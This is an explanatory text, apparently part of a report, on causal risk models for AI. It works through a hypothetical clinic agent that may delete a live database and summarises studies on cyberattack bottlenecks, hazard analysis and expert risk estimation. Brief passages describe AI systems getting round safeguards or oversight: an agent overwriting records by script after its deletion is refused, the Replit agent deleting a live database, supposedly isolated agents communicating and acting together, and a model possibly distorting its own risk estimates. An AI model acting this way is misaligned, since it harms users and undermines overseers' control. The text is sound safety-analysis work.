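A good signal must also come early enough for someone to act on it. An order to delete the live database is the strongest signal in the graph, since it raises the probability of missed treatment to 694 in 10,000. But it may come only seconds before the deletion. A wrong label raises the probability almost as much, to 684, and may be visible for months. Finding the backups on the same volume raises it to only 36.5, but the clinic can check this at any time.

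Checks also need to be reliable. Suppose an alert detects every wrong label but also flags 5% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 databases, about 100 have wrong labels. The alert flags those and about 495 correctly labeled databases, so only about one warning in six is genuine. The clinic can accept this if looking inside a database takes a minute, but staff may start ignoring the alert if each warning takes an afternoon to investigate.

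### Choosing what to measure

Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating each event's Birnbaum importance, and then putting most of the effort into getting better data on the events with the highest scores. This is a useful first filter, but better data on an important variable don't help if the decision would be the same whatever they showed. For example, the clinic would correct its labels whether 1% or 3% were wrong.

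The value of information takes the decision into account. Let a be an option, z the result of a test, and C(a) the total cost of the option, including any harm. Then

Value of information = min over a of E[C(a)] − E[min over a of E[C(a) | z]]

The first term is the expected cost of the best option without the test. The second is the expected cost if the clinic chooses after seeing the result.

For example, the clinic is considering a separate backup volume, and it considers the cost as bad as five cases of missed treatment per 10,000 tasks. Nobody has checked where the backups are now, so the 0.1 for S is the clinic's estimate of the probability that they share a volume with the database.

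| | Buy the volume | Don't buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups share the database's volume (10%) | 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 | 36.5 |
| Backups are already separate (90%) | 3.6 + 5 = 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Expected cost without an inspection | 8.6 | 6.9 |

Without an inspection, the clinic is better off not buying the volume. If it inspects the storage first, it can buy the volume only when the backups need it, which makes its expected loss 0.1 × 8.6 + 0.9 × 3.6, or about 4.1. The inspection is therefore worth up to 2.8 cases per 10,000 tasks, which probably far outweighs the effort it takes.

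The clinic is also unsure how often its reviewer wrongly approves a deletion under a correct label. It estimates 10%, but the true rate could be much higher. Whether the reviewer approves none of these deletions or all of them, the new volume would prevent between 3.2 and 3.7 cases, which is less than its cost of five. Testing the reviewer would therefore not help the clinic decide on this purchase, although it may help with another decision.

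Murray and colleagues expect risk models to guide evaluations by identifying where uncertainty is largest and where more testing would have the greatest impact. The reviewer's case shows that these can be different places.

### Bottlenecks in an AI system's abilities

Importance measures need a finished graph, which an AI developer often doesn't have. The bottleneck analysis of Wisakanto and colleagues can be used before the graph is finished. Assessors raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level while holding every other aspect fixed, and look for the levels at which new pathways to harm open up.

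Suppose the aspect is the clinic agent's access to storage. The agent can currently delete databases. At the highest plausible level of access, it could administer the clinic's whole storage account and delete backups on any volume, so keeping backups on a separate volume would no longer protect them from the agent. Access reaches the critical level when it extends to the second volume, even if the agent is no more skilled.

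Birnbaum's measure wouldn't reveal this, because it changes a variable's value without changing the arrows, and here the graph needs a new arrow from the agent's decision to the state of the backups. Bottleneck analysis can therefore be used to find pathways, and importance measures to rank the variables along them.

The aspect can also belong to the society around the AI system. Wisakanto and colleagues, for example, apply the analysis to "collective epistemics", a society's shared ways of working out what is true. If these weaken, an AI system could manipulate people on a large scale without any new capabilities, so an assessor who varied only the system's capabilities would miss this risk.

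The method depends on the assessor's judgement of what is plausible and does not estimate how likely the system is to reach that level. It is closer to risk achievement worth than to improvement potential, because it is used to examine how bad things could become.

### Bottlenecks in cyberattacks

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define a bottleneck as any stage that takes at least 10% of an attack's estimated resources. They reason that AI is most dangerous where it lets attackers do slow, expensive or highly skilled work with few resources.

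One method for studying cyberattacks has four steps: selecting typical attacks, finding their bottlenecks, choosing tests of whether AI could make those stages easier, and combining the results. The selection drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other incidents. It produced seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of previously unknown software flaws.

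To check the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten offensive security experts at Google about 13 high-impact attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money each stage would take a Google security expert of median skill without AI tools. Each expert estimated two attacks, so seven attacks had two estimates and six had one. The experts then commented on one another's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

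| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Weaponization | Builds the malware or other tools | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Delivery | Gets them to the target | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
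| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |
| Command and control | Directs the malware from outside | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data or causes damage | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |

The paper doesn't clearly explain its counts and averages. The shares add up to about 100% and some are below the 10% threshold, so they are probably averages over all the attacks, with the counts showing how often each stage was a bottleneck. The last row depends heavily on SolarWinds. Without that attack, the average cost of "actions on objectives" falls from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share falls to 11%. Weaponization and reconnaissance are more convincing bottlenecks because they recur in many attacks. In major data breaches, the bottlenecks were spread more evenly.

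Rodriguez and colleagues then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, an experimental model at the time, 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, but only one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded in 40% of attempts at "operational security", which includes avoiding detection, but in only 6.25% of attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. They also found that existing tests had too little coverage of evasion and of staying inside a system undetected. The success rates are a poor guide to current models, which are much more capable.

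The framework is meant to measure how far AI lowers an attacker's costs, but the published results are mostly success rates, which don't show how many days or dollars a real attacker would save. Even a very large saving at one stage has a limited effect on the total cost. If AI eliminated the cost of weaponization, an attack with the average cost shares would still cost 64% as much as before. But if weaponization is what stops less skilled attackers from trying, the number of attacks could rise far more than you would expect from the saving.

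Murray and colleagues prefer to look for bottlenecks by estimating how likely each step is to succeed. They think this may apply to more kinds of risk than estimating cost does. It suits the clinic's accident better, since nobody spends resources on causing it.

### Going round a bottleneck

A bottleneck on one route is a poor place to stop an attacker who has another route. Suppose there are two ways to destroy the clinic's bookings. Route A takes 100 hours, 60 of them in a single stage, and Route B takes 120. If the clinic doubles the work in that stage, Route A takes 160 hours and the attacker switches to Route B, so the attack takes only 20 hours longer than before. To delay the attacker further, the clinic has to make both routes harder or strengthen something they share, such as the backups.

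AI can cause the same switch without any change by the clinic. If B includes 90 hours of writing software and AI cuts those 90 hours to 30, B takes 60 hours in total and becomes the attacker's first choice. The slowest stage of A then no longer matters. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the effort each stage takes, and they plan to keep updating the attacks and bottlenecks they study.

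A related weakness of studying past attacks is that it misses routes that were too expensive before AI. All 13 attacks in the survey also had, or could have had, exceptionally serious effects, so a stage that stops most attackers might appear to cost little in a sample of those who got past it, especially when the cost estimates assume the skills of a Google expert.

Whether a stage meets the 10% threshold also depends on how finely an analyst divides the attack. If an attack has seven stages that cost the same, each accounts for about 14% of the total cost and all seven are bottlenecks. If the analyst splits the same attack into 20 equal steps, each accounts for 5% and there are no bottlenecks. Analysts who compare attacks should therefore use the same stages for all of them.

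An AI agent can bypass a bottleneck without intending any harm. If it overwrites the records with a script after its deletion request is refused, as in the earlier event-tree example, G no longer blocks every pathway. The clinic could look for such routes by running the agent on a copy of the database, refusing its deletion requests, and watching what it tries next.

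## Checking the structure before adding estimates

A reviewer has to accept the clinic's graph or send it back before anyone estimates its probabilities. Five tests can help with that decision. The first two need only the graph and its documentation, so it makes sense to run them before the others, which need data or other people's time.

| Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Every arrow has a stated mechanism | The only reason for an arrow is that one event came before the other |
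| Every hazard leads to a harm and to someone who can act on it | A hazard has no path to a harm, or nobody has the power to change its causes |
| The independences that the graph implies hold in the data | Two variables still vary together once the analyst has allowed for their shared causes in the graph |
| A second team reaches a similar graph | The two graphs would lead to different decisions |
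| The graph can reproduce past incidents | The harm depended on an event that has no variable or arrow |

### A mechanism for every arrow

A mechanism explains how the cause changes the effect, in terms specific enough that an observation could contradict it. For the arrow from W to M, the clinic could write that the agent reads each database's label and treats "test" as permission to delete. If this is true, hiding the labels should reduce the number of orders to delete mislabelled databases. "Poor data management leads to unsafe deletions" is too vague to test.

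*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes language models that look for the causes of faults in the software of autonomous heavy vehicles. The clinic could borrow the paper's format for hypotheses, each of which consists of one falsifiable causal statement, with evidence for and against it, predictions and open questions. One of the models checks the links in its causal graph by tracing logged messages back to the code that produced them. The clinic can likewise check the agent's log to see whether the agent read the label before it ordered a deletion.

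Missing arrows need a reason too. The clinic's graph has no arrow from S to N, so it assumes that the location of the backups doesn't affect how quickly staff can rebuild the bookings. Suppose the clinic keeps copies of its letters to patients with the backups. A deletion that erases the backups would also erase those copies, and staff would have less to work from, so the graph would need the arrow.

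### From each hazard to a harm and a person

In the clinic's graph, Hazard 1 (no usable copy of the bookings) has a path to H, but Hazard 2 (staff working from an incomplete or outdated list) does not, because the equation for H covers only the loss of the whole database. The reviewer should ask the clinic either to add the missing variables or to state that the model excludes Hazard 2.

The reviewer then asks who could change each cause. An administrator can correct the labels, and the manager can change the approval screen or the agent's permissions. But if an outside company stores the backups and the contract lets that company decide where, nobody at the clinic can change S. The manager would have to renegotiate the contract or plan for the backups to fail.

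Software can do part of this check. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard analysis tool that flags any safety requirement without a responsible person or component. It also flags vague words such as "adequate" and "timely".

### Independence in the data

A causal graph makes predictions about data before it has probabilities. In the clinic's graph, only the label influences both M and G. Among databases with the same label, the agent should therefore be equally likely to order a deletion whether or not the reviewer would approve it.

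Suppose the clinic tests this on 200 mislabelled copies of its database. The agent orders 180 of them deleted. The reviewer judges all 200 separately and would approve deleting 160.

| Reviewer's decision | Copies | Deletions ordered if the graph is right | Deletions ordered in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would approve | 160 | 144 | 158 |
| Would refuse | 40 | 36 | 22 |

The agent and the reviewer tend to avoid the same mistakes, so something other than the label must connect them. Perhaps some copies have names like "bookings_live", which both take as a warning. If so, the name needs its own variable, with arrows to M and G. Without that variable, the clinic would multiply 0.9 by 0.8 and conclude that both go wrong on 72% of mislabelled databases, but in the trial both went wrong on 79%.

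A graph can pass this test and still be wrong. The data would show the same independence if the agent's orders caused the wrong labels, rather than the reverse. Only an experiment or knowledge of the mechanism can establish the direction of an arrow.

Some independences can't be tested at a single clinic. Its backups are either on the same volume or not, so its records contain only one value of S at a time. The agent's developer could compare 200 clinics. If 20 have backups on the same volume and 20 have backups that won't restore, about two should have both faults if the faults are independent. If 12 have both, the faults probably share a cause, such as a neglected IT department. The chance that the backups are no help is then 14%, not the 19% that independence would give, because the faults overlap. Leaving a common cause out of the model can therefore make a risk estimate too high as well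 as too low.

The reviewer shouldn't run this test on accident reports alone. Whenever patients missed treatment through this pathway, at least one of the two backup faults was present, so a clinic whose backups were on a separate volume must have had backups that wouldn't restore. In these reports, each fault would be more common where the other was absent, even if the two were independent across all clinics.

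Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their parameters as independent, rarely with any justification. They expect an AI system's capabilities to be highly correlated across the steps of an attack, because a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

### A second team

The fourth test is whether the graph depends on who drew it. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) calls this repeatability. To check it, different analysts apply the same method to the same system and compare their results. The paper includes no such study, but it observes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective and that fixed modelling steps seem to help.

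The second team should receive the scope and the system description but not the first team's graph, because approving someone else's graph is easier than arriving at the same one independently. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), one person drew 500 graphs of how faults spread through software, with help from algorithms or a language model, and two reviewers accepted or rejected each one. The reviewers agreed on 97.4% of their decisions, but each accepted about 97% of the graphs, so random decisions at that rate would have agreed about 94% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.59.

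Choosing the variables may be the hardest step for a second team to reproduce. In *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), two experts assigned roles to the events in accident reports and agreed with a kappa of 0.83 to 0.91, but someone had already divided the reports into events for them. Two teams at the clinic would have to do that themselves, and one might treat "the backups are no help" as a single variable while the other uses two, S and U.

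Teams also use different names for the same thing. An earlier version of Tetteh and colleagues' tool compared analyses by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two language models gave the same controllers different names. The clinic should match variables by meaning before it counts arrows.

Even then, the count of shared arrows can be misleading. Suppose the second team draws every arrow except the one from W to G. The graphs share six of seven arrows, an overlap of 86%. But the second graph gives an estimate of about 1 case of missed treatment per 10,000 tasks instead of 6.9, and it makes a second reviewer look like the best safeguard. The teams need to settle whether the approval screen shows the label before the clinic uses either graph.

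### Replaying past incidents

The analyst replays an incident by setting the graph's variables to the values in the incident report and checking whether the equations produce the harm. In the Replit accident described earlier, an agent deleted a live database that its development work also used. No label was wrong, so in the clinic's graph the deletion can only be the 1-in-1,000 mistake that the agent makes under a correct label. If the clinic's agent ever runs tests on the live database, the graph needs another cause for M.

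One accident covers only one kind of failure. For a broader test, the reviewer can use the six mechanisms that Hoffmann (2025) identified in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Hoffmann studied the "chain of harm", the series of events between an AI system's deployment and the resulting harm, in more than 200 reports from the AI Incident Database. The last column of the table applies the mechanisms to a graph that contains only the AI model's properties and outputs.

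| Mechanism | Example from Hoffmann | What a model-only graph leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that create fake sexual images of people without their consent | The developer's and the user's intentions |
| Misuse | State-sponsored hackers use ChatGPT for phishing | The user's intention and the target's defences |
| Attack on the AI system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards | The attacker's aims and what they do with the output |
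| AI failure | An algorithm miscalculates the home care that disabled people need | How the agency acts on the result |
| Failure of human oversight | Software flags 97% of recorded English tests as suspicious, and reviewers declare more than half of those invalid | The reviewers, and so the failure itself |
| Integration harm | A gunfire detector sends out so many police officers that they respond more slowly to emergency calls | The police force's limited staff, and so the cause of the delay |

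A model-only graph can show at least part of the first four mechanisms, such as whether the AI model obeys a harmful request or makes an error. It can't represent the last two. In the language test case, the software's output would have been the same even if the reviewers had rejected its results, so no variable in the graph distinguishes the harmful outcome from the harmless one. In an integration harm, the AI system works as intended, so the graph shows nothing wrong. Hoffmann also warns that efforts to prevent harm that focus only on models could neglect these two mechanisms.

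The clinic's graph includes a reviewer, so it can represent a failure of oversight. It doesn't yet include an integration harm. For example, staff might stop practising how to rebuild the bookings because the agent has made database work look easy. Adding this harm would require an arrow from the agent's use to N.

Incidents can also reveal a missing connection between agents. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated and acted together in July. A causal graph that assumed the agents were isolated was therefore missing an arrow between them.

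A graph can fit every past incident just because it has a variable for each one. The clinic could guard against this by building its graph from some incidents and replaying others to test it. Hoffmann did something similar by applying the six mechanisms to a new random sample of 200 incidents. AI failure contributed to 89 of them. In 48 cases, the reports didn't show whether someone had misused an AI model or designed it to cause harm.

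Reports often lack the details a replay needs. The AI Incident Database relies on journalism, so it is skewed towards incidents that attract attention, and Hoffmann suspects it underrepresents integration harm. It also can't easily record harms that build up without a single event. Expert investigations leave gaps too. For *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026), two analysts classified 59 nuclear events and disagreed on eight. In some of these, the report mentioned a poor interface but didn't clearly identify it as a cause. When a replay fails, the reviewer should therefore check whether the graph or the report is incomplete.

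### How much detail is enough

Modelers can always split a variable into smaller ones. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't settle how far to take this. More detail can capture dependences that a simple graph misses, but it requires more data and stronger assumptions. Participants doubted that the added complexity is worthwhile when evidence is scarce, because precise results may rest on poorly grounded guesses.

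The clinic could split N into three stages: finding patients' contact details, reaching the patients and re-entering their appointments. Suppose staff estimate an 80% chance of finishing each stage in time. All three then succeed with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51, so N is about 0.49. If each estimate could be off by ten percentage points either way, N could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.66. A timed exercise measures N directly, so the split adds uncertainty without helping the clinic choose a safeguard. The arrow from W to G, by contrast, is worth including because it changes how the safeguards compare.

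A detailed graph may still cover only a few of the ways harm can occur. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on risk, because they leave out many scenarios. The clinic's estimate of 6.9 cases per 10,000 tasks covers only one of its 27 combinations of task, target and mistake. It is a lower bound on the total only if it isn't too high for that one combination.

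Lower bounds are useful for comparing safeguards or finding the largest known pathways, but showing that a system is safe enough requires an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues report that nobody has objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is complete enough, even in cybersecurity, where analysts have shared lists of attack methods. The reviewer can at least require the clinic to list the scenarios it left out and explain why it omitted each one.

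A graph that passes review can become outdated. Jackson and colleagues propose recording the evidence and confidence behind each assumption, so that the graph's maintainers can see which assumptions new information affects. Workshop participants generally favoured updating a causal model after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and not only on fixed dates.

### Several models instead of one

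Workshop participants nearly reached a consensus that the field will need several risk models, partly because models serve different purposes. A model for deciding whether a risk has crossed a limit has to be clear about cases near that limit, while a model for choosing safeguards has to show how each safeguard interrupts the pathway to harm. A single model used for both purposes could give distorted answers.

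The other reason is that comparing models can reveal which assumptions matter. The clinic already has two models, its causal graph and its fault tree. They give different totals for harm (6.9 cases against 1.0), but in both, a separate backup volume would cut the total roughly in half. The clinic can be more confident in that conclusion because it doesn't depend on the label. The models give very different results for the second reviewer, and tracing the difference leads to the missing arrow from W to G. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement on the ranking of safeguards may matter more for decisions than an accurate total.

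They also propose averaging the results of several models, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. One method, Bayesian model averaging, gives more weight to models that have predicted better. This method is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risks because there are no past catastrophes to test the predictions against. A plain average would also be a poor choice for the clinic, since the reviewer can check the approval screen to find out which of the two models is wrong.

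### Hazard analysis by language models

Language models could make second teams and additional models much cheaper. The system in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* runs several language-model analysts in separate sessions, each with a different technique. One builds a causal graph and a fault tree, another searches more freely for causes that the graph and tree could miss, and a third traces through the code. If they find the same mechanism, the system counts that as support for it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people if the analysts share an underlying model and its mistakes.

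Tetteh and colleagues' tool applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then lists every command each controller can give and creates four blanks for it, one for each of STPA's four kinds of unsafe command. The language model has to fill in each blank or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip a category. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no blanks for that controller.

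The researchers then applied STPA to the tool itself and found hazards such as a report released with errors, or a tampered system description that steers the analysis. From these findings they wrote eight rules for the tool's operation, such as logging every request to the language model, and added them to 21 rules for the analyses it writes. To test whether language models could find the same rules, they had two pairs of models analyse a description of the tool and searched the results for matching words.

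| Models | Rules for the analysis (21) | Rules for the tool's operation (8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 12 | 3 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the weaker models' ability was the limit, not the wording of the rules. The models had all 29 rules in their instructions, so they didn't rediscover them independently. They weren't simply copying the rules either, since the eight operating rules almost never appeared when they analysed a car's emergency brakes under the same instructions. The weaker pair matched six of those eight without any rules in its instructions, compared with three when it had them, although repeat runs suggest that much of this difference was chance. An earlier run had shown the opposite pattern, which the researchers report they couldn't reproduce.

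The rules had a clearer effect on behaviour. The researchers wrote 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes such as invented citations. With the 21 analysis rules, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

The number of unsafe orders listed also depends on the language model. Five models analysed the same three systems (an emergency brake, a drug pump and a drone's landing system), and their averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe orders per system. No safety engineers scored the results, so the study can't show which list was best. The word search agreed only moderately with a language model that judged the same texts (kappa 0.39). The clinic could use such a tool to suggest hazards that its own team missed, but a person would still have to check each one, and a short list wouldn't be evidence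 that few hazards exist.

### How companies' frameworks score

Outsiders can run few of these tests on AI developers' risk models because developers publish little about them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the review that found Meta's causal pathways too coarse, shows how little they disclose. The review, which the research organisation SaferAI published in December 2025, scores 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% for no mention to 100% for exemplary practice. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' risk management framework, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

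Meta scored highest on risk modelling with 41%, followed by xAI with 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI had the best published example, a path to a biological or chemical weapon in five concrete steps. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none scored above 10% on improving those models with the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Anthropic stood out for expecting outside validation of its threat modelling, but only for the security of its AI models.

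These scores measure what companies commit to in writing. A company may do more in private or fail to keep its promises, and a detailed commitment can still describe a poor method. The scoring also involves judgement. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while another rating project, AI Lab Watch, used a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI isn't neutral, because Campos and others who wrote the underlying framework helped write the review, and SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, which came third overall.

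The ratings are also becoming outdated. A later revision notes that Anthropic released a new version of its framework in February 2026 but still scores the May 2025 version.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers at least name their hazard analysis method in these frameworks. Developers without a structured method could have one or two people try STPA on a single threat and compare the results with the hazards they already know about. Publishing the structure of a risk model would allow more thorough checks. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, which can be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They also wanted detailed scenarios shared only with trusted technical bodies, and said that an organisation that helps a developer build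 a risk model shouldn't later audit it.

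## Using the structure to estimate risk

Once a reviewer has accepted the clinic's graph, the analyst can read off which eight numbers to find. W, S, U and N need one each, and M and G need two each because they depend on the label. The arrows also show how to combine the numbers.

### The cost of dropping a dependence

As the clinic's equations showed, treating M and G as independent makes harm appear to be 1.0 case of missed treatment per 10,000 tasks instead of 6.9. The mistake is to use the reviewer's average approval rate over all tasks (10.7%), because the decision matters only on the 1% or so of tasks where the agent orders a deletion. About 90% of those have a wrong label. On these tasks the reviewer would approve with probability 0.007299 ÷ 0.00999, or 73%, which gives the right answer:

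0.00999 × 0.73 × 0.19 × 0.5 ≈ 0.00069

The 73% changes when the labels do. If the clinic corrected them all, it would fall to 10%.

The error from assuming that steps are independent can grow with the number of steps. Suppose an attack has five steps, and attackers succeed at each step half the time. If the steps are independent, about 3% of attacks succeed. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 30% of attacks succeed. An AI system that is good at every step could have the same effect as a skilled attacker.

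The number of possible correlations among n parameters is n(n − 1)/2, which gives 10 for five parameters and 45 for ten. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical reason to keep models small. A causal graph reduces the number of correlations to estimate. The clinic's six causes of harm form 15 pairs, and the two arrows from the label explain why three of them are correlated (W with M, W with G, and M with G). The graph treats the other 12 as independent, an assumption the clinic still has to justify.

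### Six steps from scenario to total

The method of Murray and colleagues multiplies four factors:

Expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

For the clinic's accident, the "actors" are agents and the "attempts" are their tasks. Suppose 200 clinics with the same set-up each run one clean-up a week, and 30 patients miss treatment whenever one goes wrong. The expected total is 200 × 52 × 0.000693 × 30, or about 216 missed treatments a year. The method reaches such a total in six steps:

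1. Choose a small set of scenarios.
2. Split each scenario into the four factors, and split the probability of success into separate steps.
3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, mostly from past incidents.
4. Choose an indicator of AI capability for each factor, usually a benchmark with tasks that range from easy to hard.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if an AI model could solve the tasks up to a given difficulty.
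6. Combine the answers into a range for the total harm.

Experts estimate the probability of each step in an attack by assuming that the previous step succeeded. This accounts for dependence in the same way as the reviewer's 73%, provided that nobody can reach a step without completing all the earlier ones. If attackers have two ways to complete a step, its probability depends on whether they can try both. In the earlier clinic example, changing the label works 30% of the time and tricking an administrator works 20% of the time. If the two attempts are independent, an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. An attacker who gets only one attempt has at most a 30% chance.

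Experts also review the figures for the world without AI, and might simply accept them. To test this, Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert.

In the fifth step, experts follow the IDEA procedure ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons as a group and answer again.

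A computer then fits a probability distribution to each answer. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of patients affected, the mean of this distribution is

(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the fitted range. With a best guess of 20 patients and a range from 10 to 90, the mean is 30, because the long upper end pulls it above the best guess.

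The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with random values. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It uses only one expert per run because someone who expects more attacks to succeed may also expect each to do more damage. Suppose one expert estimates a 10% chance of success and damage of $1 million, and another estimates 50% and $5 million. Their expected losses are $0.1 million and $2.5 million, which average $1.3 million. Averaging each factor first would give 30% × $3 million, or only $0.9 million.

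The model still omits some dependences. For example, a higher chance of success might attract more attackers, but Murray and colleagues leave this link out to keep the calculation manageable. They also expect the method to underestimate harm when rare disasters cause most of it. If 99 attacks cost $1 million each and one costs $1 billion, the average is about $11 million, but an expert who pictures a typical attack will say $1 million.

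### Nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied this method to nine scenarios, using two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them.

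They compared three levels of AI. The first, the baseline, is AI that is of no real use to attackers. The second is the state of the art in October 2025, when the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The third is AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. The table shows how estimated yearly harm changed between the baseline and the October 2025 level. Attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states).

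| Attacker | Attack | Estimated harm with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments | Largest increase |
| Level 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Increase |
| Level 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Increase |
| Level 3 | Overloading a service with traffic | Increase |
| Level 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Increase |
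| Level 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Decrease |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Increase |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Increase |
| Level 5 | Espionage against targets of interest to states | Decrease |

Most of these estimates come from a language model rather than people. The explanation in its output for the two decreases was that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease results from how the mean is calculated, because the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. In the example of the clinic's patients, if an estimator raised the best guess from 20 to 22 but gave a range from 15 to 30, the mean would fall from 30 to about 22, even though the estimator thought the typical case had become worse.

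The large increase for phishing is also uncertain because neither benchmark tests skill at deceiving people. The estimators had to infer that skill from an AI system's ability to solve hacking tasks.

The researchers also used logarithms, which turn a product into a sum, to calculate how much each factor contributed to the change. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled their chance of success, harm would rise eightfold. The number of attackers would account for log 2 ÷ log 8, or one third of the change, and the chance of success for two thirds. Across the nine scenarios, no factor was consistently the most important, although the number of attempts per attacker never ranked first. A defender who assumed that AI mainly increases the number of attacks would therefore choose the wrong priorities in some scenarios.

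At the third level, estimated total harm was much higher again. AI systems have improved a lot since October 2025, so this level may now be closer to reality than the second. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

### People and language models as estimators

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Ten factors with five benchmark tasks each would have required 50 sets of estimates per round, so the researchers skipped factors with a baseline probability of at least 85%. For all nine scenarios, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert checked these estimates for implausible values.

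In the scenario that both the humans and the language model estimated, their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied. If one estimator's figures for actors, attempts and damage were each 70% lower than another's, the first estimator's total would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the other's. The human and language model estimates of the increase in harm sometimes differed more than tenfold.

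The human estimates aren't a reliable standard either. A minority of very high values pulled the mean above the middle half of the estimates. Experts should have given wider ranges where their estimates were far from the group's average, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine experts. One expert's figure with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

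The language model made a different mistake, sometimes estimating a smaller effect for a harder task even though its instructions said that an AI system able to solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones. Its five "experts" agreed with one another more than the people did, but perhaps only because they were too similar. Murray and colleagues also found that switching between the two benchmarks changed its estimates by no more than 3.6 percentage points, so the estimates were consistent, though not necessarily accurate.

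Using a language model to estimate risk is also circular, as Jackson and colleagues point out, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one under assessment. A more capable model might infer what its estimates are for and distort them. Policymakers may also trust a language model less than human experts, even if it forecasts as well. Generalist forecasters with strong records are another option, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much AI helps with one step of a cyberattack.

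### Bayesian networks for deciding whether a limit has been crossed

A regulator deciding whether to allow a system at all may not need a full distribution of harm. In their work on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues argue that a limit should be clear, quantitative and based on evidence. Many existing limits don't meet that standard. One of OpenAI's applies when a model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", which gives no amount of harm and no probability. California's SB 53 refers to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but gives no minimum probability for them.

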